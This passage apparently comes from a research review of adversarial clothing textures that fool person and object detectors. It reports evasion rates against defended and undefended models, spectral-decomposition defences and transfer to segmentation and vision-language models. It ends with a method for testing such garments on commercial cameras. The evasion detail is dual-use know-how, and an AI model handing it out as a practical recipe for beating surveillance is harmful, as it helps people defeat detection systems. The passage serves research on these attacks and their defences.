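Many defences look for a small area that differs from its surroundings, then blur it or cut it out before detection. A texture that covers all the clothing contains no such area, and cutting out the whole texture removes most of the person. In the 2025 study, Zhang and colleagues found that SAC, a defence that cuts out suspected patches, lowered Faster R-CNN's AP@0.5 from 89% to 48% for people in harmless random patterns, presumably because it removed their clothes from the picture. They also made one shirt and pair of trousers to evade three versions of Faster R-CNN, one undefended and two with different defences. On film, the clothes evaded the undefended version in 96% of frames and each of nine defended versions in at least 64.8%. Seven of those nine used defences that had played no part in designing the clothes. Adversarial training, in which the detector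 learns from attacked images, gave the best protection. It cut the success rate of clothes made against the undefended detector to 5.5%, but not that of clothes made with this defence in mind. The test used only two people and a strict IoU threshold of 0.5, which inflates success against Faster R-CNN, and the designers dropped the camouflage style because they weren't concerned with a natural look.

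*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer defence that looks for unusual contrast at several scales rather than for a patch-shaped area. It splits the picture into fine and coarse detail, blurs the areas where the detail is unusually strong, and passes the result to an adversarially trained detector. Zhang, Chang and colleagues report an AP@0.5 21.73% higher than that of earlier defences, even against attacks designed to get past this one. The defence should work best on garish patterns. They compared the detail in AdvTexture and the patch of Thys and colleagues with random pieces of ordinary photographs, and a muted camouflage might stand out much less. They acknowledge that an ordinary T-shirt with a loud pattern can contain the same kind of detail.

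### Vision-language models and commercial cameras

Vision-language models learn from captioned pictures, so they may rely on different features from a detector trained on bounding boxes. Liu and colleagues' segmentation tests offer a small hint of this. They made a texture against two detectors, then measured how well three segmentation models, which label every pixel, still marked the car. The overlap with the car's true area fell from 85% to 55% for MaskFormer and from 84% to 71% for KNet, but only from 84% to 80% for SAN. SAN is presumably the Side Adapter Network, which is built on the vision-language model CLIP. If so, the texture barely affected the only one of the three models that had learned from captions.

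Replacing one of the two training detectors with KNet, a segmentation model, reduced SAN's overlap to 63%. But it also made the texture less effective against detectors, and Cascade R-CNN's average precision rose from 22% to 29%. Part of that loss of effectiveness may come from training on one fewer detector rather than from covering segmentation as well.

All these transfer tests use published detectors, which may differ from the software in a commercial camera. An operator can test a texture on a commercial system without the model's weights by filming the same people in the adversarial garment and in a similar random print, from the cameras' actual positions. This would show whether the texture works more directly than any transfer table.
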